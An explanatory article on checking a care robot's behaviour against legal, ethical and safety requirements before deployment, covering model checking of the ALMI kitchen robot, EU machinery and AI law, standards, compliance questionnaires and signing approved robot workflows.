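# Automated compliance checking of robot behaviour before deployment

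## What it means to check a robot's behaviour before deployment

Automated compliance checking uses software to compare a robot's planned behaviour with legal, ethical and safety requirements before the robot is deployed. It needs a list of the requirements, called a catalogue, and a description of how the robot responds to events, called a behaviour model. The behaviour model must be precise enough for software to analyse. The check produces a pass, a score or a list of violations.

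### The ALMI robot

A care robot built for a kitchen illustrates most of the difficulties of checking a robot's behaviour before deployment. The ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) used a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, to help a person with mild motor and cognitive impairments cook a meal. According to PAL Robotics' *Project ALMI pilots*, the project began in 2021 with funding from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, and its partners were the University of York and PAL Robotics, which makes the TIAGo.

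The robot stands between 110 and 140 cm tall and moves at up to 1 metre per second. Its arm reaches 87 cm and carries 3 kg. It navigates with a laser scanner, detects objects and people with a 3D camera on its head, and speaks and recognises speech. In the kitchen it gives instructions one step at a time and repeats them if necessary. It fetches ingredients and utensils, and tells the user where to find things it cannot reach or handle. It also has to cope when the phone rings halfway through or somebody switches off the light. If it cannot deal with an unsafe situation itself, it raises an alert.

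Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use this prototype as their worked example. They describe two jobs that the project defined with potential users and carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona: helping with a simple pasta dish, and calling emergency support when the user is lying on the floor or there is a fire. For checking, they reduce the robot to a short list of capabilities. These include events, which happen at an instant, and measures, which are values the robot can read when it needs them.

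| Capability | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MealTime | event | a timer signals that the user's meal is due |
| InformUser | event | the robot triggers a notice to the user about the meal |
| RemindLater | event | the robot puts the notice off |
| HumanOnFloor | event | the robot detects a person lying on the floor |
| SmokeDetectorAlarm | event | the smoke detector goes off |
| CallEmergencySupport | event | the robot calls for help |
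| userOccupied | measure | whether the user is busy with something private |
| humanAssents | measure | whether the user agrees to a call for help |

A robot can place a call without asking anyone, and the team added the last entry, humanAssents, only because the guidance on AI ethics pointed to the user's autonomy. A robot's equipment can also raise ethical questions. Once it has a camera, somebody must address the privacy of the user and any visitor.

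### From requirements to a decision

Calinescu and colleagues divide the work into five stages, from listing capabilities to verifying the finished agent. Counting the modelling and the physical tests separately and adding the final decision gives seven steps.

1. Choose the requirements. Lawyers, ethicists, regulators, developers and future users decide which laws, standards and values bear on this robot in this setting. They need the list of capabilities in front of them to do it.
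2. Write the requirements as criteria or rules. "Respect the user's autonomy" is too vague to check, while "ask before calling for help" is something that a person can answer yes or no to and a machine can test. The Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, an entry in an online collection of such rule sets, lists four people who wrote the ALMI rules: a computer scientist, an engineer and two specialists in moral psychology, one of whom also has a background in law. The list has no carer and no patient on it, although carers and potential users had helped to define the robot's tasks.
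3. Check the rules. Software looks for rules that contradict one another or leave a danger uncovered. The people who wrote the rules then decide what to change.
4. Model the robot. Engineers write down its behaviour as a workflow, a state machine or something similar.
5. Check the model against the rules. Software, or a person with a questionnaire, makes the comparison, and the engineers revise the design where it fails.
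6. Test the robot. Engineers run it in simulation and then in a laboratory or a mock home, and end users and regulators may have to accept the result.
7. Deploy or cancel. The organisation that will answer for the robot decides, with a regulator or an independent assessor involved where the law requires one.

These steps are iterative. For example, a rule about unconscious people may require a sensor that the robot lacks, and the team then returns to the list of capabilities. Calinescu and colleagues treat cancellation as a proper outcome of the process. The stakeholders may be unable to agree on the requirements, an extra capability may be too expensive or technically infeasible, or the robot may no longer be useful once the engineers have removed whatever was objectionable. But a company that has paid for six steps may not be willing to stop at the seventh, and the process cannot force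 it to.

The early steps deserve more attention than they usually get, because later steps cannot repair a bad catalogue. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) calls precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite of verification, and adds that what is obviously reasonable to a person in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements for a machine. Engineers usually specify functions for a narrow setting, but a robot in a home also meets visitors and bystanders, who each have some claim on how it behaves.

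### Models, traces and counterexamples

A behaviour model can be very small. For example, a robot might start in a state called Waiting. When HumanOnFloor happens, it moves to a state called Asking and reads humanAssents. If the user agrees, it issues CallEmergencySupport; if not, it goes back to Waiting. The model leaves out motor currents and camera images, which makes it short enough to analyse.

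A trace is one possible history of the robot, a sequence of events in time. In one trace of the small model, HumanOnFloor occurs, a minute passes, the user agrees, and CallEmergencySupport follows. A property is a statement that each trace either meets or breaks. This trace meets the property "if a person is on the floor and agrees to a call, the call follows within four minutes".

Model checking is an automatic search through all the behaviours of a model for one that breaks a stated property. Even a small model has infinitely many behaviours, because a robot can wait, fetch and wait again for ever, but it has few distinct situations. For the four-minute property, the software needs to track only the robot's current state, the user's answer and the number of minutes since the fall. It can stop counting at five minutes because the robot has already broken the rule by then. The software tries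 every possible next move from every situation it can reach, and finishes when it finds no new situations. Larger models have many more situations, sometimes too many for any computer to check.

When the search finds a violation, the checker returns a counterexample, which is the trace that leads to it. Calinescu and colleagues give one for a hypothetical ALMI design in which the engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responded to an emergency. The design was drawn in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software. In the trace the tool returned, the meal is due, the user is free, and the robot tells the user so. A minute later it starts to fetch ingredients, and then the user falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the fetching and another two to get the user's agreement and call for help. The call therefore comes five minutes after the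 fall, one minute later than the rule allows.

This trace shows the engineers where the delay comes from, which a bare "fail" would not. It also shows why an exhaustive search is worthwhile. The robot normally responds to a fall at once, so a tester who staged falls only while it was idle would have passed it every time. However, a counterexample proves something only about the model. If the engineers had modelled the fetching too coarsely, the five-minute delay might be impossible on the real robot, and they would have to correct the model instead of the robot.

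Some model checkers work with probabilities and return a number. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes later work on the same kind of robot, in which a graph represents the home. The nodes are places and the edges are paths, each with a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot gets through. The software computes how likely a plan is to succeed before the robot carries it out, but people still decide what probability is high enough.

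Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements are the right ones. The original ALMI rule for falls forbade the robot to call emergency support for four minutes if the user did not assent, but an unconscious person cannot assent. A robot that obeyed the rule would therefore pass verification even though it delayed the call for an unconscious user. Checking the robot against the rule would not reveal the mistake in the rule itself.

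### Four claims behind the word "compliant"

If the engineers repair the design and the checker then finds no violation, someone will call the robot compliant. "Compliant" could refer to at least four claims, which need different evidence.

The check supports the claim that the model satisfies the requirements in the catalogue. An exhaustive search by a sound tool gives strong support because it covers every behaviour in the model. It does not cover anything the engineers left out of the model or any requirement missing from the catalogue.

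The claim that the robot matches the model is about a physical machine. In the model, HumanOnFloor is an event that simply happens, but in a flat the camera has to be pointing the right way, there has to be enough light, and the detection software has to recognise a person half hidden by a table. Calinescu and colleagues note that existing tools can automatically translate a verified RoboChart model into program code. This carries over the decision logic but gives no assurance about the camera. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a team formalised 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps orbital debris. The experiments showed that requirements which appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

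A robot's program can also change after approval, so that it no longer matches what was checked. *A Cryptography-Powered Infrastructure to Ensure the Integrity of Robot Workflows* (2021) points out that a safety certification holds only for the unchanged program. If somebody on the shop floor raises the speed setting, the certification no longer applies, even though the robot performs the same sequence of actions.

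Conformity assessment is the legal procedure by which a manufacturer or an independent body shows that a product meets its legal requirements. A compliance check of the robot's behaviour can supply evidence for this procedure, but the two overlap only in part. For the ALMI robot, the EU's AI Act and its data protection regulation impose duties of risk classification, transparency and data protection, and some of these fall on the company and do not concern the robot's behaviour. The catalogue of requirements for a compliance check may also include ethical requirements that no statute contains, such as not disturbing a user who is busy with something private.

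Finally, safety in use depends on what happens to people. Even if a robot meets the four-minute rule, nobody may answer the emergency line, or the user may trip over the robot on the way to the stove. A robot can also break a rule without doing harm, as when a meal reminder comes a minute after its ten-minute limit. The trials that Stefanakos describes give more direct evidence about safety in use, because a real TIAGo shared a home-like space with a person whose movements were sometimes hard to predict. When the person departed from the predicted path, the robot's own sensors and safety mechanisms prevented collisions, so the plan that the software had checked in advance was only part of the protection.

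### Questionnaires and mathematical verification

There are two main ways to compare the robot with the catalogue. In one, a person answers a questionnaire about the robot's program and software scores the answers; the Austrian project complAI built a prototype that does this. In the other, software checks a formal model by search or proof. The fall example used this method, and the team wrote its rules in SLEEC, a small language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. People call both methods "automated", but the first automates only the scoring.

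When the check is a questionnaire, a person makes the judgement and the software handles the administration. The software does not examine the robot's program to check that the answers are true. FFG's *complAI*, the Austrian research funding agency's record of the project, states that people derive the questionnaires from the catalogue by hand. The software links the questions to the robot's workflow and recommends or refuses approval, and an approved workflow receives a digital signature. In the complAI consortium's closing presentation, a user fills in the answers, and the robot's workflow engine later runs only workflows whose signatures it can verify.

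Formal verification automates the check. The tools that Calinescu and colleagues use translate the rules and the RoboChart diagram into mathematical form, search for violations and return any counterexample they find. People still have to write the rules, build the model and decide how to fix any violations.

In the imagined ALMI design, the model checker found an exception to the rule that the robot calls for help within four minutes of a fall. On a questionnaire, its engineers would probably have ticked "yes" for this rule in good faith, because the robot nearly always follows it. But a questionnaire can cover matters that nobody knows how to express as a property of traces, such as whether the user's family understands what the camera records. The same robot program can be checked both ways. *A Formal Verification Approach for Robot Workflows* (2021) presents a verification scheme that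 accepts workflows in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes, and complAI's questionnaires assessed workflows in the same notation.

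## Choosing the laws, standards and ethical guidance to check against

A questionnaire and a model checker both need a catalogue of rules to check against, and nobody publishes a ready-made one for robots in general. The right sources depend on what the robot is for, where it works, who comes near it and what it records. An assessor therefore starts with a description of the robot in use, then looks for the laws that apply, the technical standards that spell out those laws, and any ethical guidance the team wants to add.

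### Machinery law

The main law for the ALMI kitchen robot in the European Union is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Until then, the directive governs new robots, and dealers may still sell robots after that date if they reached the market under the directive before it.

"Machinery" roughly means a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a drive system and is assembled for a specific application. A machine that lacks only its application software also counts, so a TIAGo is machinery even before anyone loads the cooking program.

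Where a robot is used, and for what purpose, can exclude it from the Regulation. The Regulation does not apply to machines specially built for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories. This exclusion may cover a prototype in a university's mock kitchen, but not the same design once a care provider buys it. Household appliances for domestic use are also excluded if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner is easy to classify under this rule, but a robot that hands pans to a person with a cognitive impairment is harder, so the assessor should write down the reasons for the team's decision. If the manufacturer claims that the robot compensates for a disability, medical device law may also apply.

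Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, which are mandatory clauses on design and construction. Most clauses apply only if the robot presents the hazard they address, so the manufacturer uses a risk assessment to select the relevant ones. The assessment has to cover both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning what people will predictably do against the instructions. For example, a user who has fallen may try to pull herself up by the robot's arm. If the risk assessment overlooks this, the catalogue will still include the stability clause, but the engineers will test the robot with too small a load.

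Some of the wording is hard to turn into a yes-or-no check. For example, when an objective cannot be met with the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. Software cannot decide what is close enough, so the team has to set a threshold beforehand and record who chose it.

### When a learned safety function needs an independent assessor

Most machinery needs no outside assessment. The manufacturer examines its own design, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking to claim that the product meets EU law. Annex I, the Regulation's list of categories with stricter procedures, does not mention care robots by name.

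However, Part A of that list has two entries on machine learning. One covers safety components that rely on machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the other covers machines with such systems built in. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must take part in assessing both. It can examine a specimen of the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or examine each machine individually. For a built-in system, the stricter procedure covers only that system, and the manufacturer can still assess the rest of the robot without a notified body.

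A safety function is one that serves a protective measure, so its failure could increase a risk. A trained detector that halts the arm when a hand comes near is a safety function, but software that recognises a packet of pasta is not.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear, because the Regulation gives no technical definition, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The term might cover only systems that go on learning after delivery, or also models whose parameters were learned in training and then fixed, as most deployed models' are. On the narrow reading, few robots would need a notified body for this reason, while on the broad one almost any robot with a learned protective stop would. The ordinary sense of the word favours the narrow reading, since a fixed network does not evolve. But a fixed network can still fail in ways its makers did not foresee, which is a good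 reason to have an outsider examine it.

A manufacturer can avoid the question by using a conventional laser scanner to trigger the protective stop and the learned detector only for convenience. But devices that detect the presence of people are in Part B of the list, so the scanner's maker may assess it without a notified body only by following standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

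### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest product duties, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emotion recognition, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their role in a regulated product.

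The Omnibus also left only a few of the Act's articles applying directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the Commission adopts them, an assessor knows which subjects they will cover but not their wording, and can only leave labelled gaps for them in the catalogue.

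AI is high-risk by this product route only if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. For a care robot, whether a notified body is involved and whether the AI counts as high-risk can therefore both depend on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is unsettled.

The two laws also define safety differently. Under the AI Act as amended, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety, or to property. ALMI's fall detector appears to fit, because its purpose is to get help to a person on the floor. The Machinery Regulation's definition reads more naturally as covering hazards the machine creates, and the robot did not cause the fall. The detector may therefore count as a safety component under the AI Act without performing a safety function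 under machinery law.

If the developers added a feature that inferred the user's mood from her face, the robot would become high-risk by use. The special treatment of machinery does not cover robots that are high-risk by use, so the full duties would apply from December 2027. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that talk to people have also had to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

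### Data protection, and a contrast with the United States

The Omnibus leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place alongside the AI Act. A camera that follows a person around her kitchen collects personal data, and a record of her falls is health data, which has stronger protection. The organisation that controls the data needs a legal basis for using it. It may collect no more than the purpose requires, must tell people what it collects, and must assess the impact beforehand if the risk to them is high. Consent is one possible basis, but a weak one if the user's impairment makes it doubtful that she understands what she is agreeing to. A person who uses a robot purely for her own household is exempt from the GDPR, but a company that receives the video is not.

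Machinery law and data protection law can place competing requirements on the same feature. For self-evolving systems, the Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and to keep it for a year. If those records contain camera images, the data protection duty to collect as little as possible also applies, so an assessor needs to read both laws to specify the log correctly.

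Laws in related areas may also belong on the list. Osborne Clarke's *Robotics at a global regulatory crossroads* (2025), a law firm's overview, lists the EU's rules on general product safety, cybersecurity and product liability, and a British law on the security of connected devices. The liability rules matter to a compliance check mainly because, after an accident, a court will in some circumstances presume that an AI system was defective, and the manufacturer will want records to rebut that presumption.

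The United States has no general equivalent of CE marking for robots. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, which protects a paid carer more directly than it protects the user. Much of the detail comes from voluntary standards. According to The Robot Report, the American standards system has adopted the first part of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, as a national standard. For service robots, Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* names UL 3300 as the North American requirement. A customer or insurer may insist on certification to such a standard, and a court may treat the standard as evidence of reasonable care. But meeting it gives a manufacturer no general legal presumption of compliance of the kind available in Europe.

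### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Laws on machinery mostly state aims, such as that a robot must be stable and must stop as quickly as possible. Standards bodies turn these aims into limits and test methods. In the EU, a standard gains legal weight after a European standards organisation adopts it at the Commission's request and the Commission assesses it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets this harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers, so authorities must treat it as compliant with them unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by other means that its design meets the law.

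The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. A standard written in 2014 is unlikely to cover a clause on self-evolving behaviour that lawmakers added in 2023. A manufacturer that checks a standard's behavioural rules but skips its force measurements does not get the presumption either. If no suitable harmonised standard is produced, the Commission may issue common specifications, which also give the presumption. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can give it for the clauses on tampering and control systems, to the extent that it covers them. For high-risk AI in machinery, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on standards made for the AI Act until equivalent ones exist under machinery law.

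For the care robot the obvious standard is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", according to *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. A new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots. In late 2026 the 2014 edition still appears to be current. The catalogue page of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists the new text as a final draft awaiting approval, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September summary of a trade magazine's guide, also describes it as unpublished. However, Intertek already advertises training on "EN ISO 13482:2026", so an assessor should check ISO's catalogue again on the day the team finalises its list.

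iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, a catalogue entry for the 2024 draft, notes that the draft also contains no requirements for road traffic or for carrying people. A team that wanted its robot to carry the user to bed would need another source. Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482*, another catalogue entry, links the draft to both the old machinery directive and the new Regulation. The link shows which laws the drafters intend the standard to support, but only the reference in the Official Journal creates the presumption of conformity.

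If the same arm worked on a production line, the assessor would check it against ISO 10218:2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the finished application, so the arm's maker and the firm that installs it must meet different clauses. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the 2025 edition as the first major revision since 2011 and as more explicit about functional safety, which concerns how reliably the control system carries out its protective functions. The revision also includes the requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document.

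Neither standard was written for robots that have to balance. Cutting the power makes most machines safer, but a two-legged robot without power falls over and could hit someone. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots of this kind. ZDNet Korea reports a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3. She said that ISO approved the project in May 2025, that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and that they aim to publish around May 2028. Because the experts could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, they defined the scope by the need for active balance, whatever the robot's shape. They are also trying to avoid overlap with ISO 13482. The wheeled TIAGo stays upright when it loses power, so the ALMI team can leave ISO 25785-1 out. Anyone who deploys a walking robot in 2027 will have to interpret the Regulation's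 general clauses on stability and emergency stops without a finished standard for balancing robots.

### Ethical guidance

A robot can meet all of this and still treat its user badly. BS 8611 (2016, revised 2023), a British Standards Institution guide to the ethical design of robots, adapts safety engineering methods to such problems. It defines an ethical hazard as a potential source of ethical harm, including harm to psychological well-being and to society. Designers identify the hazards, judge the risks and look for ways to reduce them. For the kitchen robot, the hazards might include misplaced trust, loss of privacy, deception if the user comes to believe the robot is fond of her, and loss of human company if relatives visit less because the robot is there. The guide offers recommendations, which the team has to turn into criteria itself.

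Three standards from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, are useful here. IEEE 7000 describes a process in which a team asks stakeholders what they value and traces those values through to system requirements. An assessor would look for the records of that process. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for several groups including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one of the levels for users, a person can ask the robot why it has just done something and get an answer, and a behaviour model can represent this. IEEE 7007 is an ontology, a set of formally defined terms and relations for topics such as norms, privacy and accountability. It adds no duties for the kitchen robot, but it can stop two people writing a catalogue from using "consent" in different senses.

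Ethical guidance is voluntary, so a manufacturer could choose only the parts that its robot already satisfies. The best protection against this is a dated record of every source the team considered, with a reason for each rejection.

### Sorting the clauses by the evidence that can settle them

Before anybody writes a formal rule, the assessor should ask what evidence would show that the robot had broken each clause. If the evidence is a sequence of events, the assessor can check the clause with a behaviour model. If it is a force, a distance or a sharp corner, somebody has to measure or examine the hardware. If it is a missing record, somebody has to inspect the documents. If it is a person being confused, distressed or misled, the check needs human judgement, preferably with future users present. Many clauses involve several kinds of evidence and need to be split first.

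The table does this for eight clauses from Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, with the ALMI robot in mind. The third column gives examples of properties that engineers could check with a model checker.

| Clause | What it means for the care robot | What a behaviour model can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.6(g), communication | The robot tells the user what it is going to do and why | An announcement comes before every arm movement | Judgement: does this user understand the announcement? |
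| 1.1.9, protection against corruption | The robot identifies its safety software and collects evidence of changes | Nothing | Documents: software list, protection measures and change log |
| 1.2.1, task and movement space | The robot does nothing beyond its defined task and area | No trace contains a command outside the task | Measurement: do the base and arm stay within the area? |
| 1.2.4.3, emergency stop | The stop works in every mode, and releasing it does not restart the robot | Both of these properties | Measurement: how fast does the arm actually stop? |
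| 1.2.6, loss of power or network | An interruption causes no hazard | The robot does not start by itself when the connection returns | Measurement: does the gripper hold a pan when the power fails? |
| 1.3.1, stability | The robot does not tip over | Nothing | Measurement: tilt and load tests with the arm extended |
| 1.3.4, edges and surfaces | Parts within reach have no sharp edges | Nothing | Measurement: examination of the casing |
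| 1.3.7, moving parts | Contact with the arm does not injure, and working beside it does not cause undue stress | Nothing, unless the model includes distances and speeds | Measurement of contact forces; judgement about stress |

A behaviour model can be used to check parts of four of the eight clauses, but none completely. If it included distances and speeds, it would also cover part of a fifth clause, the one on moving parts. The share for the whole annex would be lower, because many of its other sections concern matters such as lighting, materials, seats and guards. By contrast, a model can cover nearly all of the ALMI rules, because the team wrote them in terms of the robot's own events and measures. A claim that a robot "passed every rule" therefore means little without knowing which clauses were never turned into rules.

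Two requirements in the table, on communication and on task and movement space, apply only to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour or logic. ALMI's decision logic is fixed, so its manufacturer could argue that neither applies. A sensible team would still keep both in the catalogue, marked as voluntary rather than legally required.

Data protection and ethical requirements divide in the same way. Traces can be checked to see whether the robot deletes video after 24 hours, but the legal basis for recording the video has to be checked in documents, and people who know the user have to judge whether she believes the robot is fond of her. Each catalogue entry should therefore state its source and edition, the part of the clause it covers, and the kind of evidence needed to check it. The edition matters because ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, according to ZDNet Korea's account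 of a talk by Franklin, and a care robot may well stay in service longer than that.

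## Scoring a robot program with questionnaires and sealing the approved version

When a requirement depends on documents or human judgement, a team usually checks it with a questionnaire. The Austrian project complAI built a prototype for this. It was a small exploratory study that ran from February 2020 to January 2021 with a budget of about €242,000. The software company BOC coordinated the project, and the other partners were the robotics institute of JOANNEUM RESEARCH, philosophers at the University of Vienna and criminal lawyers at the University of Linz.

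### From a workflow to an approval

In the pick-and-place test task, a small robot arm, the Dobot Magician, took products from a range and put them in a shopping basket. The closing presentation of the FFG-funded project shows three versions of the program. The first was a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place through transitions. Each transition sent a command to the arm, and changing the sequence meant redrawing the diagram. The second was a flow chart in which the sequence was still fixed, but an external service determined which products the arm would pick. The third was a workflow in BPMN, a notation for business processes, and the software that ran it could also adapt the sequence during the task.

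The choice of version affects what an assessor can approve, because the Petri net shows her every movement in advance, while the adaptive workflow shows only how the robot will determine its movements. That process depends partly on external services she may never have examined.

To assess a program, the user picks it from a list and answers its questionnaire. The software bases its recommendation on preset thresholds. The table shows how people and software share the work.

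| Step | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the questions | Write the criteria and turn them into questions | Links the questions to the robot's workflow |
| Write the program | Draw the workflow | Runs it in a simulation with the industrial robot's own software |
| Assess it | Study the workflow and answer the questions | Compares the answers with the thresholds |
| Approve it | Take responsibility for the decision | Recommends or refuses approval, and signs an approved version |
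| Start the robot | Request the run | Verifies the signature, then runs the program or aborts |

The project sorted its criteria by whether they concerned the use case, the AI methods or the technical control of the robot. FFG reports that technical criteria can apply to any use, but that legal and ethical questions should be worked out for a specific one. For example, it makes sense to ask whether the program limits the speed of the arm for almost any robot, but whether the robot records people has different implications in a warehouse than in the kitchen of a person with a cognitive impairment. A team that buys a general questionnaire should therefore expect to rewrite the legal and ethical parts.

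complAI showed that the pieces could work together. It did not test whether the questionnaire finds hazards that the engineers had missed. Woitsch, Utz and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Model-Based Process Assessment for trustworthy AI in Robotic Platforms*, describe laboratory experiments and prototypes, and discuss the move to real-world applications only as an outlook.

### How a good score can hide a serious failure

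Suppose a questionnaire for the ALMI care robot has 20 questions worth one point each, and the pass mark is 80%. If the robot's emergency stop does not work in one operating mode but the robot meets the other 19 requirements, it scores 95% and passes.

The team could make the emergency stop worth five points. The robot would then score 19 out of 24, or 79%, and fail. But if somebody later adds ten easy questions and the robot earns a point on each, it scores 29 out of 34, or 85%, and passes again with the same defective stop. This can happen without anyone cheating, since each new question may be reasonable.

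A better solution is to let certain answers end the assessment whatever the total. For example, a questionnaire for AI projects on the MediaLaws website (2025) requires the team to suspend it if a decision relies completely on the AI system and nobody can override it. For the care robot, "no" to the emergency stop question should have the same effect. Separate pass marks for legal, ethical and security questions would also help, because a strong security result could then not make up for a weak ethics result.

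The same questionnaire also gives teams a lot of freedom in scoring themselves. If a stop button can interrupt the system, the team chooses a risk level from 1 to 10, so two honest teams with identical stop buttons could enter 2 and 9.

Combining very different matters in one number makes these problems worse. Robotics4EU, an EU-funded project, set out to design a maturity score for how well a robot meets society's ethical values and economic, legal and social needs. Such a score may help compare robots, but a manager who looks only at the total cannot tell whether a robot has a legal defect or is merely expensive. The report should show the failed items above the total.

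### Whether developers know the rules they answer for

Developers need to know which rules apply to their robot before they can reliably answer questions about compliance. The COVR Toolkit, an online tool from an EU project on robots that share space with people, helps them find those rules. According to *D1.2 Report on usefulness of LIAISON* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021), the developer filters by the robot's field of use and appearance, and the Toolkit lists the relevant directives, regulations and standards. It also offers guidance on risk assessment and protocols for safety tests, but it does not score or approve the robot.

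The protocols are valuable because standards may require a manufacturer to validate a safety function without specifying how to take the measurements. LIAISON, a project at Leiden University, asked developers and others in robotics about such difficulties in early 2021. Most participants in its workshop found protocols a clear and valuable guide to validation.

LIAISON was more critical of the Toolkit's legal information. Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance*, report that the Toolkit did not explain how voluntary standards relate to binding law, or distinguish EU regulations, which apply directly, from directives, which member states have to turn into national law. A developer could therefore have a correct list of documents without knowing which ones were legally binding. The Toolkit also covered only a few types of robot,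 and developers had no way to report a rule that did not fit their robot.

The project's surveys suggest that this is a common problem. Of 26 respondents, 45% said that their robot did not fit the category in the standard, and 40% did not know whether it was a medical device. On another question, all 15 respondents said that they understood the difference between standards and the law, but about a third of them were still confused about it. These samples are small, and the respondents came largely through the project's own networks, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. But the last result shows that self-reports can be misleading, since the "yes" answers alone would have suggested that nobody needed help.

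### Vague questions and wrong answers

Some questions are unreliable because the rules behind them are vague. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, requires that a robot's wrong decisions cause no "unacceptable risk of harm". As Drukarch and colleagues point out, it does not say what makes a risk acceptable. If the question repeats the clause, each person who answers it will apply their own limit. The same problem affects other AI systems. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) find that there are still few concrete mappings from the Act's broad requirements to checks that somebody can carry out.

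A better question refers to a specific observation. For example, "Is the arm safe near the user?" could become "Did the arm stop before contact in all 50 trials with a dummy hand, and where is the test record?" The new question covers less, but two people with the same record should give the same answer.

The people who answer can also introduce errors. The person who knows the robot best has often built it and may want it to pass. She may also describe the robot as she designed it and forget a shortcut that a colleague took. Long forms are another problem. Few people answered the surveys LIAISON used in its own research, and the project concluded that busy people received too many surveys and saw little value in them. Developers can still rush through a questionnaire when it is compulsory.

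Wrong answers often leave signs, such as a column of "yes" answers with no documents attached. Another sign is disagreement between two people who fill in the form separately, which usually means that the question is vague or one of them lacks information. The reviewer can also compare the answers with the workflow. If someone answered that the robot announces every arm movement, but the diagram contains a movement with no announcement before it, the answer is wrong or describes an older version.

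### When a questionnaire is the right choice

A questionnaire suits matters that people have to judge. For example, *The trustworthy and acceptable HRI checklist (TA-HRI)* (Kraus, Babel and colleagues, 2022) provides questions and recommendations for designing robots that people can trust and accept. A questionnaire is also useful at the start of a project, when there is no behaviour model to analyse and changes are still easy to make. It is a poor choice for rules about timing, such as the four-minute rule for falls.

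A questionnaire can determine who must be consulted instead of producing a score. Ghafourian, Tauber and colleagues propose five questions for industrial AI projects, including whether a project processes sensitive data about employees or expands the monitoring of their work. If any answer is yes, the company must involve the works council, which represents the employees. The people in the discussion then make the judgement, so small scoring errors matter less, although a false "no" would still keep the works council out.

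The same group plans a tool in which a language model would generate a checklist from the relevant standards and adapt it to what the user already knows. They present it as an alternative to manual checks, which they call subjective. The tool might find rules that a small company would overlook, but it has not been tested yet. The user would still supply the facts about the project, so the problem of self-report would remain. The language model could also omit or misstate a rule, so somebody who knows the standards would have to review its questions.

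*Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2025) relies more on evidence. Its catalogue of 21 controls covers reliability, transparency, fairness, robustness and privacy across data collection, training and evaluation. The assessor selects the properties that matter for the system, then the controls that apply to them. Each control collects evidence, such as logs, performance figures or documents, and the assessor reaches a positive or negative decision. Software can carry out some controls, such as checking for overfitting, where a model has learned its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. Others, such as checking whether the training data is labelled correctly, need a person.

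Their worked example is a system that outlines tumours in medical scans. The control for data diversity passes if the images come from at least three scanner makers and include three specified types of scan. This is much harder to answer carelessly than "Is the data diverse?" But the control for an appropriate baseline only requires evidence that the developers compared the model with another one, so as described, it would pass even if the model had done badly in the comparison.

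The scheme is preliminary and covers AI systems in general. For a care robot, an assessor could apply it to the trained software that recognises a person on the floor. The scheme has no controls for the arm's movements or the order of the robot's actions.

### Signing the approved program

Months may pass between approval and the first run, and somebody could edit the program in the meantime. *A Cryptography-Powered Infrastructure to Ensure the Integrity of Robot Workflows* describes the scheme that complAI used to detect such changes. The scheme represents a robot program as a queue of workflows, each with parameters such as a speed or a target position. A compliance service, a trusted component separate from the robot, signs the approved queue and later verifies the signature.

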